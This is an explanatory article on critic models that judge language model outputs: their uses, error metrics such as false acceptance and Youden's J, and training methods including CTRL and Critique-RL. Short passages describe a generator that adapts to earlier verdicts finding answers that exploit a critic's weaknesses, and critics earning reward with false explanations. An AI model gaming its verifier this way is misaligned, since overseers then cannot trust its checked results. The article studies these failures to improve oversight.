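# Critic models for language model outputs: how their feedback is used and whether they can decide when to stop

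## What is a critic model, and what is it asked to do?

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's output, describes what is wrong with it and returns a score or verdict. Developers use critics on programs, mathematical solutions, plans and summaries, both while training a model and after deploying it.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, give a short example. The task was to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a function that compared the parity of each number with the parity of its index. That function also requires even numbers at the even indices, which nobody had asked for. On the list [7, 3, 5, 9] it would return False, although the numbers at indices 1 and 3 are both odd. The critic's reply had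 three parts: an analysis that identified this mismatch, a suggestion to test only the numbers at odd indices, and the judgment "Incorrect". A revision that follows the suggestion needs one line:

```python
return all(nums[i] % 2 == 1 for i in range(1, len(nums), 2))
```

The generator is the model that writes the program. The critique is the critic's written account of the fault, and the verdict is its decision to accept or reject the program. The generator receives the critique as a new message and writes another version, which the critic then reads. This revision loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. In Xie and colleagues' system, the loop stops the first time the critic's verdict is "correct". They also prompt the critic not to write the solution itself, so any improvement has to come through the wording of the critique. Other papers call the critic a verifier, judge, grader or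 evaluator, and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the generator the "actor".

Critics came out of a worry that training models on people's ratings of their outputs works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models on work that people cannot easily evaluate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made the early case that critiques could partly remedy this, because confirming a bug is easier than finding one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics to help people review code. In much of the later work, the critique goes to another model instead of a person.

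### Four jobs

In the example the critic guides a revision, so its critique has to be specific and accurate. A correct verdict with a vague or false explanation does little to help the generator improve its answer. In some of their tests, Xi and colleagues took the verdict from an oracle, a checker that has access to the right answer, so the critic only had to explain it. They also found that a critic's feedback and judgment don't always improve together. When they rewarded a small critic (Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school mathematics) only for what happened to the answer after revision, its feedback improved, but its judgment improved on one kind of answer, either correct or wrong, and got worse on the other.

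A critic can also choose among candidates. In a procedure known as best-of-N, the generator writes several answers to the same problem, the critic scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a round-robin version in which a model scores every pair of candidates and the system adds up each candidate's wins. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a critic that scores every answer 0.2 too high still picks the same winner. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that even a good critic cannot find a correct answer if none of the candidates is correct.

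In training, the critic's score can serve as the reward, so the generator's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), one model scores the responses during training, and frontier models, which are too expensive to run at that volume, grade the resulting generators. An occasional wrong score among many thousands does little harm, but a consistent error is worse because training can push the generator towards responses that the critic wrongly favours.

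The critic's last job is to decide when to stop, and this job depends the most on a single verdict. The critic must judge whether an answer is correct, often with nothing to compare it against. Accepting a wrong answer ends the loop that might have caught the error, while rejecting a correct answer sends it back for a revision that may break it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two errors compound when the critic rejects a valid plan, the revision damages it, and the critic then accepts the damaged version. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) explains a further risk of repetition: a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can find answers that exploit the critic's weaknesses, so a critic that is reliable on isolated answers can still accumulate false acceptances. Some coding products already give the decision to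 stop to a separate evaluator.

The same critic may be useful for several of these jobs, but more for some than others. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on records of coding agents at work. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by unit tests. They used the 148 issues on which some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt solved 73.8% of these issues, compared with 57.9% for choosing at random. Stopping at the first attempt that scored above 0.5 beat random choice by 17.7 percentage points and took 1.35 attempts on average. Using the critic's scores to choose training examples helped much less, raising another model's success rate on the full benchmark from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six issues.

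### Critics and exact checkers

A critic learns its judgments from data, and any of them can be wrong. An exact checker, such as a suite of unit tests or a proof assistant, applies fixed rules. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant in this literature, a small program called the kernel verifies each step of a formal proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements", and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction.

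Unit tests have the same gap, and it can be large. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower because of how the sample was chosen, but faulty tests caused many of the recorded failures.

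A model can also write a program to check answers. The computer runs the program exactly as written, but the model's choice of what to check is as fallible as a critic's judgment. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of such programs, checkers that rejected every answer to their task, right or wrong, accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections in the main records.

Exact checkers also explain little. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder the raw results of running its programs on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and one revision raised its success rate from 7.88% to 8.97%. When the model first wrote a critique based on the same results, the rate reached 11.76%.

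A model that criticises its own answer under a new prompt is easy to confuse with a separate critic. Self-checking needs no extra training, but any gap in knowledge that caused a mistake is still there when the model checks its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, found that the odds of a wrong verdict in self-checking were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Because that figure compares wrong answers with right ones, it does not by itself show whether models favour their own answers or just have difficulty spotting errors.

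A standard reward model takes a problem and an answer and returns only a score. The score is useful for ranking answers or for training, but it contains no feedback that a generator could use to revise its answer. Some reward models write a critique before giving the score, mainly to make the score more accurate.

"Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic is a value network that estimates the reward still to come. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking the Critic* that, for a language model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, this estimate is the probability that a half-written answer will end up correct. The network writes no critique; its estimate serves as a baseline that makes training updates more stable, and developers usually discard the network after training. Li and colleagues propose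 keeping the network, freezing it and using its output as a reward, so that it acts as a reward model.

### Measuring a critic

Suppose a critic scores 100 answers, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong, and accepts every answer that scores above 0.5.

| Score | Verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | accept | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | accept | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |
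| 0.40 | reject | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | reject | 3 | 17 | 0.15 |
| All | | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

The false acceptance rate (FA) is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, here 16 of 40, or 0.40. The false rejection rate (FR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 0.10. Discrimination, written J, is 1 − FA − FR, here 0.50. A perfect critic has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero, reversing them would give a better critic. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls for reporting both error rates, because a critic can reach an FA of 0 by rejecting everything or an FR of 0 by accepting everything, and J is 0 in both cases.

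Statisticians call this measure Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over plain accuracy because it does not depend on the share of test answers that are correct. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs were violations. One judge was 90% accurate and caught 57% of the violations; another was 85% accurate and caught 76%. The second judge had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, despite its lower accuracy. When a critic compares two generators, the difference in its acceptance rates is the real difference in their accuracy multiplied by J. If a better generator got 70 answers right instead of 60, this critic's acceptances would rise only from 70 to 75.

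J does not show which kind of error a critic makes. Raising the threshold in the table to 0.9 lowers FA to 0.10 and raises FR to 0.40, so J is still 0.50. The change makes a large difference to stopping, though, because 4 of 40 accepted answers are now wrong instead of 16 of 70. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on the generator. If the threshold were 0.5 again and only 20 of the hundred answers were correct, the same error rates would let through 18 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* aims to control the expected value of this share, called the false discovery rate.

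AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, as in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026). The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 1,779 of them and ties in 432, so the AUROC is (1,779 + 216) / 2,400 = 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

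A critic with a respectable AUROC can still choose badly. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their critic that both reached an AUROC of 0.62 on the SWE-bench attempts. When they picked from eight attempts at each issue, one version's picks solved 73.8% of the issues and the other's solved 45.6%, well below random picking. This is probably partly because AUROC pools answers to different problems, so a critic can score well by recognising easy problems even if it cannot rank the attempts at any one of them. Li and colleagues' value network had an AUROC of 0.965 overall but 0.842 within problems.

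Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a critic's scores match the share of answers that are correct. If a critic is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. In the table, only 60% of those answers are correct. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. For the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The result depends on the choice of bins, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count among ECE's weaknesses. They also checked the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

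Neither AUROC nor ECE can replace the other. Halving every score in the table keeps the order the same, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but no score then reaches 0.5 and the critic rejects all 100 answers. Giving every answer a score of 0.6, the overall share correct, reduces ECE to zero, but the scores no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this second case.

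The effect of revision depends on three more quantities. Baseline success, p, is the share of answers that are correct before revision, which is 0.60 in the table. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes correct, and the damage rate, d, is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. If the generator revises every answer, the share correct afterwards is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. With c = 0.25 and d = 0.05, revision corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers and makes 3 of the 60 correct ones wrong, leaving 67 correct.

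Papers use different names for these rates, and sometimes the same symbols for different rates. Wu and colleagues write α for c and β for d, whereas in *Bounded Loops* α and β are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) calls d the "break rate". Xie and colleagues report an upward and a downward change that look like c and d, but their numbers add up only as shares of all answers (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). Dividing by the shares that were initially wrong and initially correct gives a c of 4.73 / 92.12, about 5%, and a d of 0.85 / 7.88, about 11%. One round of revision with their trained critic therefore broke roughly one in nine of the programs that had been correct.

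## How is a critic trained to give useful feedback?

Developers can run a program against its tests, but they have no comparable test for a critique. Two critiques of the same wrong answer may point to different lines and both lead to a good revision, while a third that reads just as well may not help. Much of the work in training a critic therefore goes into finding a training signal. Early critics learned to imitate critiques written by people, while later ones learned from how the answer changed after the generator read the critique. This second signal costs less to collect and better reflects whether a critique is useful, but it does little to improve the critic's verdicts on whether answers are correct.

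### Imitating written critiques

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains a problem, an answer and a written critique, and training raises the probability that the critic will produce that critique when given the problem and answer. Saunders and colleagues collected critiques of summaries from human annotators. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used the resulting dataset, which has 14,230 training examples. Few tasks have nearly that many, and the other human-written dataset in *RL4F*, on planning everyday activities such as putting on a costume, had 253. The paper also points out that people cannot keep up with a model that produces outputs rapidly. McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT also needed people to insert bugs into code.

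A stronger model can write critiques far more cheaply than people can, but a critic trained on them also learns the stronger model's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to reduce these mistakes by having four models, including GPT-4, separately criticise each of about 32,100 answers. Each model listed the flaws it found, with a location, a description, a suggested fix and a severity. GPT-4 then sorted the flaws into seven quality categories, dropped or corrected the bad ones and merged the rest into a single critique. Fine-tuning InternLM2-7B, a small open model, on these critiques raised the quality of the critiques it wrote from 3.73 to 5.71 on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4. The same model reached only 4.42 after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a set of GPT-4 critiques more than eight times as large.

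Pooling critiques from four models probably explains only a small part of that lead. In a direct comparison, a critic trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17, against 5.07 for one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. Teaching the critic to prepare before criticising an answer seems to have mattered more. It learned to first describe the task, list the criteria that applied and, for most kinds of task, write a reference answer. When Lan and colleagues left these steps out of the training, the score fell from 5.71 to 5.12. GPT-4 was also involved in both producing the training data and grading, which may have inflated the gain.

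*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to train a critic when human critiques are limited. The method extracts criteria from these critiques, and a second model, the MetaCritic, uses such criteria to guide and reward critiques of other answers for which only the outcome is known. After training, the critic works without the MetaCritic. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

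### Keeping only the critiques that work

If a critique leads to a correct revision, that is some evidence that the critique was good. On problems with known answers, this test takes only computing time. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline called AutoMathCritique on this idea in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*.

The researchers first produced wrong solutions to criticise, mainly by running Llama3-8B on two standard problem sets, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH. Some were the model's own failed attempts. For others, the researchers took a correct solution and made the model's choices more random from a certain step onwards, so they knew roughly where any error began. For the rest, they told the model to insert a particular kind of mistake. GPT-4o then criticised each solution step by step, using a correct solution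 and any known details of the error as hints.

The generator then revised each solution ten times, given the critique. A critique stayed in the dataset only if more than 30% of these revisions were correct. Requiring only one correct revision would have kept critiques that the generator had not used to reach the correct answer, while a much higher threshold would have removed good critiques because of the generator's own mistakes. The resulting dataset, MathCritique-76k, has 76,321 examples, and human annotators rated 1.2% of the samples they checked as low quality.

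Critics fine-tuned on this data helped a Llama3-8B generator solve more of the MATH test problems. The generator solved 17.22% on its own. After a revision, it solved 24.26% with an 8-billion-parameter critic, 33.94% with a 70-billion-parameter critic and 39.98% with GPT-4o as the critic.

The smaller critic correctly judged 75.7% of the MATH solutions, but rejecting every solution would have been right about 83% of the time, because about 83% of them were wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were right only 51.3% of the time, yet the generator reached 25.56% accuracy with its critiques, slightly higher than with the smaller trained critic's.

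Lan and colleagues used revisions to filter the data for a second stage of training. They paired better and worse critiques of the same answer according to GPT-4's ratings, trained a reward model on the pairs and used that model to train the critic further. Because GPT-4's ratings contain errors, they also had four small models revise each answer eight times with each critique, and kept a pair only if the better-rated critique led to better revisions on average. The further training raised critique quality from 5.71 to 6.07 with this filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without the filter. The critic's scores for the answers agreed with human judgments almost equally well in both cases (correlations of 0.63), so checking only the scores would not have revealed the drop in critique quality.

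A critique can also get credit for a successful revision it didn't help produce. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that a strong generator may correct its answer after reading a vague or irrelevant critique. Its method therefore keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness as guidance.

### Writing critiques with the solution in hand

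GPT-4o could write critiques for Llama3-8B because it was a much stronger model, but the strongest models have no stronger model to write critiques for them. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a system that tries to train a critic without one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the critiques on which it will be fine-tuned, with a correct reference solution in place of a stronger model.

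Without a reference solution, the model tended to approve wrong steps that it did not understand. With one, it first analysed the concepts and likely pitfalls of the problem. It then checked the solution under review step by step until it reached an error. Finally, it gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution. The training examples leave out the reference solution, so the critic learns to produce the same critique without it.

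A reference also lets the model reject an answer without finding an error in the solution. Some critiques approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. To remove these, the model checked each corrected solution, and the system kept only the critiques whose corrections the model judged free of errors. It kept about 51% of 665,000 problem-solution pairs, ranging from 91.8% on GSM8K to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The model made this check without a reference, the same arrangement that had led to rubber-stamping, so some bad examples presumably remained. Even so, in a trial with 10,000 training examples, the filter raised the F1 score for locating errors, which balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions, from 37.2 to 40.2.

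The full training run raised that score from 37.8 to 45.0. On a set containing only wrong solutions, the share that the model corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the original model's own solutions, accuracy after the critique rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. Many of those were already right, which left less to gain, but a model's own solutions matter most if the aim is to improve a model that has no stronger supervisor.

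Tang and colleagues also compared SCRIT with training on errors that a model had planted. These were mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, and training on more of them made the critic worse. With 170,000 examples, its average accuracy at correcting solutions was 49.0%, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT and 53.0% before any training.

### Rewarding the revision

Reinforcement learning uses the filter's criterion as a reward. The critic writes a critique, a generator with fixed weights revises its answer, and training makes the critiques that led to good revisions more likely. Nobody has to write critiques beyond a starting set, and the critic is trained on errors that the generator actually makes.

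In RL4F, the early form of this method, Akyürek and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to criticise a version of GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. For planning and summarisation, the critic's reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revision and a reference text. For a third task, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, the reward was lower the more edits the revised list still needed.

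GPT-3 initially sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. Critiques from a supervised critic, trained on artificially corrupted lists, lowered this to 38.9%. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%, compared with 75.9% for perfect critiques. But GPT-3 reached 65.9% when told only "Improve the answer", so on this task reinforcement learning mostly undid the harm of the supervised stage. The trained critic had a clearer advantage in planning, where word overlap (ROUGE-1) was 22.1 with its critiques, 15.8 with the fixed instruction and 40.7 with human critiques.

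Xie and colleagues replaced text similarity with unit tests. Their two-stage method, CTRL, uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as both the fixed generator and the starting point for the critic.

In the first stage, the generator writes a program for each of 18,820 problems, and an isolated environment runs it against the tests. The outcome determines a hint. If the program passes, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails every test, the hint is to start again. If it fails only some, the hint contains an input with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashes, the hint contains the error message. The model receives the hint and writes a critique that must not mention it. As in SCRIT, the researchers then fine-tune the model to write the critique without the extra information.

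This stage improved the critic's verdicts more than its feedback. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs, rose from 61.19 to 68.55. But after one revision, the generator solved 8.36% of the CodeContests problems, the same share as with critiques from the untrained model. With the fine-tuned critic, revisions fixed more programs (3.52% of the total, up from 2.30%) but also broke more (3.03%, up from 1.82%).

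In the second stage, the critic writes a group of eight critiques of the same program, and the generator revises the program once for each. A revision earns a reward R of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (R − μ) / σ

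If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the successful critiques more probable and the others less probable. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. A further term penalises the critic for drifting too far from where it started. Xie and colleagues first tried a method with a value network, but its predictions were too unstable to use.

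The second stage raised the success rate after one revision to 11.76%. Although the critic was trained only on single revisions, more rounds raised the rate to 14.18% after two, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. Qwen2.5-Coder had solved 7.88% of problems at its first attempt, with no critique, so five rounds added 8.36 percentage points, which the paper headlines as a relative gain of up to 106.1%. About five problems in six remained unsolved. With GPT-4o as the generator, the same critic raised the rate from 20.61% to 25.45%, a relative gain of 23.5%.

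The method worked best on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent programming problems, five rounds raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 30.54% to 33.39%, and on the basic problems of MBPP+ from 77.83% to 78.68%. When GPT-4o was the generator on LiveCodeBench, it scored higher after five rounds with the untrained critic (35.54%) than with the trained one (34.11%). The trained critic also encouraged larger rewrites. After one round of its critiques, 16.61% of Qwen2.5-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs exceeded the time limit, up from 10.54% at the first attempt.

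The second stage hardly improved the critic's verdicts, raising their macro F1 from 68.55 to 69.10. Yet CTRL uses the verdict to decide when to end the revision loop.

### Why the verdict falls behind

Xi and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on AutoMathCritique, looked for the cause of this imbalance. In the GSM8K experiment mentioned earlier, they tried three different rewards. Write y for the original answer, y′ for the revised one, and let "correct" equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

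- r_refine = correct(y′)
- r_Δ = correct(y′) − correct(y)
- r_correction = 1.0 if a wrong answer becomes correct, 0.2 if a correct answer stays correct, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

With the first two rewards, the critic became conservative. Revisions made fewer correct answers wrong, but the correction rate hardly improved. With the third, it became aggressive and revisions corrected more wrong answers, but the critic did not reduce the number of correct answers that revisions made wrong.

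Unsurprisingly, r_refine and r_Δ gave similar results. The critic cannot affect whether the original answer was correct, so subtracting that answer's correctness changes the size of the reward but not which critique of a given answer scores highest.

The reward values also explain why the critic is aggressive under r_correction. Suppose the critic puts the chance that an answer is correct at q. Pressing for changes would fix a wrong answer with probability c and break a correct one with probability d, while advising no changes would leave the answer as it is. Since fixing an answer adds 1.0 to the reward and breaking one subtracts only 0.2, pressing for changes has the higher expected reward whenever (1 − q)c > 0.2qd. Under r_refine, this is true only when (1 − q)c > qd, a threshold five times as high.

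None of the three rewards depends on the verdict itself, so a false verdict can affect the reward only if it changes what the generator does. A critic loses no reward by calling a correct answer wrong if the generator keeps that answer, or by approving a wrong answer that the generator could not have fixed.

The remedy, Critique-RL, rewards the verdict directly. In the first stage the critic earns

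r_dis = 1 if its verdict on y is right, and 0 otherwise,

minus a small penalty for moving away from the supervised critic. The generator's revision plays no part. The second stage brings the revision back and maximises

r_refine + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those of the stage-one critic. The last two terms are there to protect the judgment gained in the first stage. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, and reports that the results are not sensitive to it.

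The results below are for MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model for both the generator and the critic. The CTRL results come from Xi and colleagues' own run of that method in the same set-up.

| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL (revision reward only) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, stage one | 45.9% | 78.7% |
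| Critique-RL, stage two | 48.6% | 82.8% |

CTRL and stage one improved the revisions by nearly the same amount, but stage one improved the verdicts more than four times as much. The two critics would have seemed equivalent if judged only by the accuracy of the revised answers. A second pass through both stages raised revision accuracy to 51.0% and verdict accuracy to 86.5%.

A critic that rejected every answer would score 63.1% in the last column, because 63.1% of the original answers were wrong. The supervised critic scores only slightly higher. Its discrimination J is between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on how its errors divide between false acceptances and false rejections. After stage two, J is between 0.53 and 0.73.

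Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they skipped stage one but kept the verdict reward in stage two, accuracy was 47.6% and 79.7% of verdicts were right. The order of training therefore matters less than having a reward for verdicts at all. Removing the two protective terms from stage two, which left only the reward for the revision, did more harm, especially on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. There the critic lost what it had learned about judging, and its share of right verdicts fell from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%, slightly below the supervised critic's 62.0%.

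Learning to recognise errors apparently also helped the Critique-RL critic to explain them. In tests where an oracle supplied the verdicts, this critic still led to better revisions than critics trained on revisions alone.

Critique-RL also judged answers more accurately than SCoRe, a method that trains a single model to correct its own answers. On MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-RL was 85.2% accurate at judging whether the first answer was correct, compared with 72.5% for SCoRe. The difference in accuracy in solving the problems was much smaller, at 58.4% for Critique-RL and 56.5% for SCoRe.

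### Verdicts on unfamiliar problems

A critic that decides when to stop will meet problems unlike those it trained on, and its verdicts were much less accurate in a test on such problems. Xi and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter critic with a much larger generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on TheoremQA, a set of mathematics, physics, engineering and finance questions not used in training. The generator answered 21.4% correctly. The supervised critic's verdicts were right 23.0% of the time, so it must have accepted at least 71% of the wrong answers, and probably nearly all of them.

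Critique-RL doubled the share of right verdicts to 46.6%. This implies that the critic still accepted at least 41% of wrong answers, and 68% if it accepted every correct one. When its feedback was used only as advice, it did no harm overall and raised accuracy to 23.5%. If its verdicts had also decided when to stop, work would have ended on the wrong answers it accepted.

Improvement after revision does not reliably show whether a critic judges answers correctly. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, rose from 21.6% to 29.8% on TheoremQA after it revised its answers using critiques from the supervised critic, even though only 24.4% of that critic's verdicts were right. Much of the gain probably came from having a second attempt at the problem.

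The verdict reward may also be poorly suited to deciding when to stop, because it penalises accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one equally. A critic that maximises r_dis therefore accepts any answer it rates as more likely correct than not. A developer who wants stronger evidence before the work ends would have to weight the two errors differently, or train the critic to give a score and set a threshold.

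The reward also affects whether a critic's scores are calibrated. *ProCrit* (2026) describes a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in pairs of images and text. The critic gives each answer a score s between 0 and 1, and part of its reward is s − 1 if the answer is correct and 1 − s if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected value of this part is (2q − 1)(s − 1), which is highest at s = 1 when q is above one half and at s = 0 when q is below it. The critic therefore maximises this part of its reward by giving an answer with a 60% chance of being correct a score of 1.0 rather than 0.6. The paper gives calibration as one aim of this training, but this part of the reward favours scores of 0 or 1. Penalising the squared difference between s and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) would avoid this, because the best score would then be q.

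### Later critics

Other researchers have since found the same conflict with different models and tasks. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) shows it within a single model that alternates between reasoning and criticising its own steps. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and its format, the model detected 21.2% of its wrong answers. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the F1 score for its verdicts from 34.3 to 56.1. The model judged only 4% of its answers wrong after supervised training alone, but 21% with the critique reward, which was much closer to the true share of 29%.

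Rewarding only the verdict has the opposite weakness, because a critic can earn the full reward for a correct guess with a false explanation. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that reads the record of a coding agent's work and predicts whether the result will pass the unit tests. During reinforcement learning, it earns +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. This makes training data easier to collect, since 91.3% of the examples needed only test results and no written reasoning.

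*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats such critiques, which have faulty steps but a correct final judgment, as noise in the reward. It proposes having the model correct its answer several times with the same critique and adding a reward estimated from those corrections. This improved both the model's answers and its critiques. Like Critique-RL, the method combines rewards for the verdict and the revision, but it starts with the verdict and adds the revision.

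The combination also worked on a newer model and a more open-ended task. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to generate web pages and to criticise them. Of the critics trained with only one reward, the one rewarded for its judgment did better on one benchmark and the one rewarded for helpful feedback did better on another. The full method, which uses both rewards and teaches judgment first, beat both critics.

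Small critics can also help much larger coding agents. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train critics on written critiques, then preference training on pairs of better and worse ones. The trained critic raised the issue resolution rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning alone helped all six agents, and preference training added to the gain. An untrained critic in the same role did worse than the critic from either stage, so the gain did not come merely from adding a second model.

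How much a critique helps depends on the generator, the model that has to act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) separates the critique's effect from the generator's on writing tasks, where no exact check exists. Larger critics wrote critiques that scored higher when read on their own, but the revisions improved little on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger generator improved the revisions substantially. A reward based on revisions therefore measures the critic and generator together, and a critic trained with one generator may be learning what that generator can use.

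The generator's errors also change if it keeps training, so some developers update the critic along with it, as DeepSeek did with the verifier in its proof-writing system DeepSeekMath-V2. *ExecuCritic* (2026) likewise trains its critic on the changing output of the model that writes the code, so that the critic learns to recognise that model's current mistakes.

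## How well do critics detect real errors?

Researchers test whether a critic's verdict is right, whether the critic finds the first wrong step, and whether its critique leads to a correct revision. A critic can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong solution to a problem that asks for the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three flips of a fair coin. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct correctly worked out that there are eight possible outcomes, but then counted those with zero, one or exactly two heads and answered 7/8. Leaving out the three outcomes with exactly two heads gives the right answer, 4/8, or 1/2.

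Suppose a critic labels this solution incorrect because three tails contain no heads and should not count. The verdict is right, but the reason is wrong, since no heads is fewer than two. The critic would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only verdicts, but would fail one that also requires it to identify the first wrong step, because it flags a correct step and misses the misreading of "fewer than two". A generator that followed the critique would drop one outcome and answer 6/8, which is still wrong.

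### Verdict, location and revision

In CriticBench, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, a critic analyses a solution and calls it correct or wrong. The benchmark counts every critique with a right verdict as good. To test how often this is a mistake, Tang and colleagues, who also built SCRIT, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise solutions to 100 MATH problems from CriticBench, and graduate students then read the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of these right verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor critique. The critic had either missed the true error in a wrong solution or approved a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong. One remedy is a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist.

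ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), tests whether a critic can locate an error. The critic reads a mathematical solution and must give the number of the first wrong step, or report that there is none. Later steps don't count, because they may be wrong only as a result of the first error. A critic is much less likely to succeed by guessing here than when it only has to judge whether a solution is correct. But most of the reasoning in ProcessBench is elementary, as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, so results on it provide little evidence of how critics handle hard material.

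In RealCritic, a critic model critiques a solution and then writes a corrected one. Its score is the share of corrected solutions that reach the right answer. About half of the 2,093 original solutions are already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. The best of the six models tested, o1-mini, averaged 65.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, though both models are now old.

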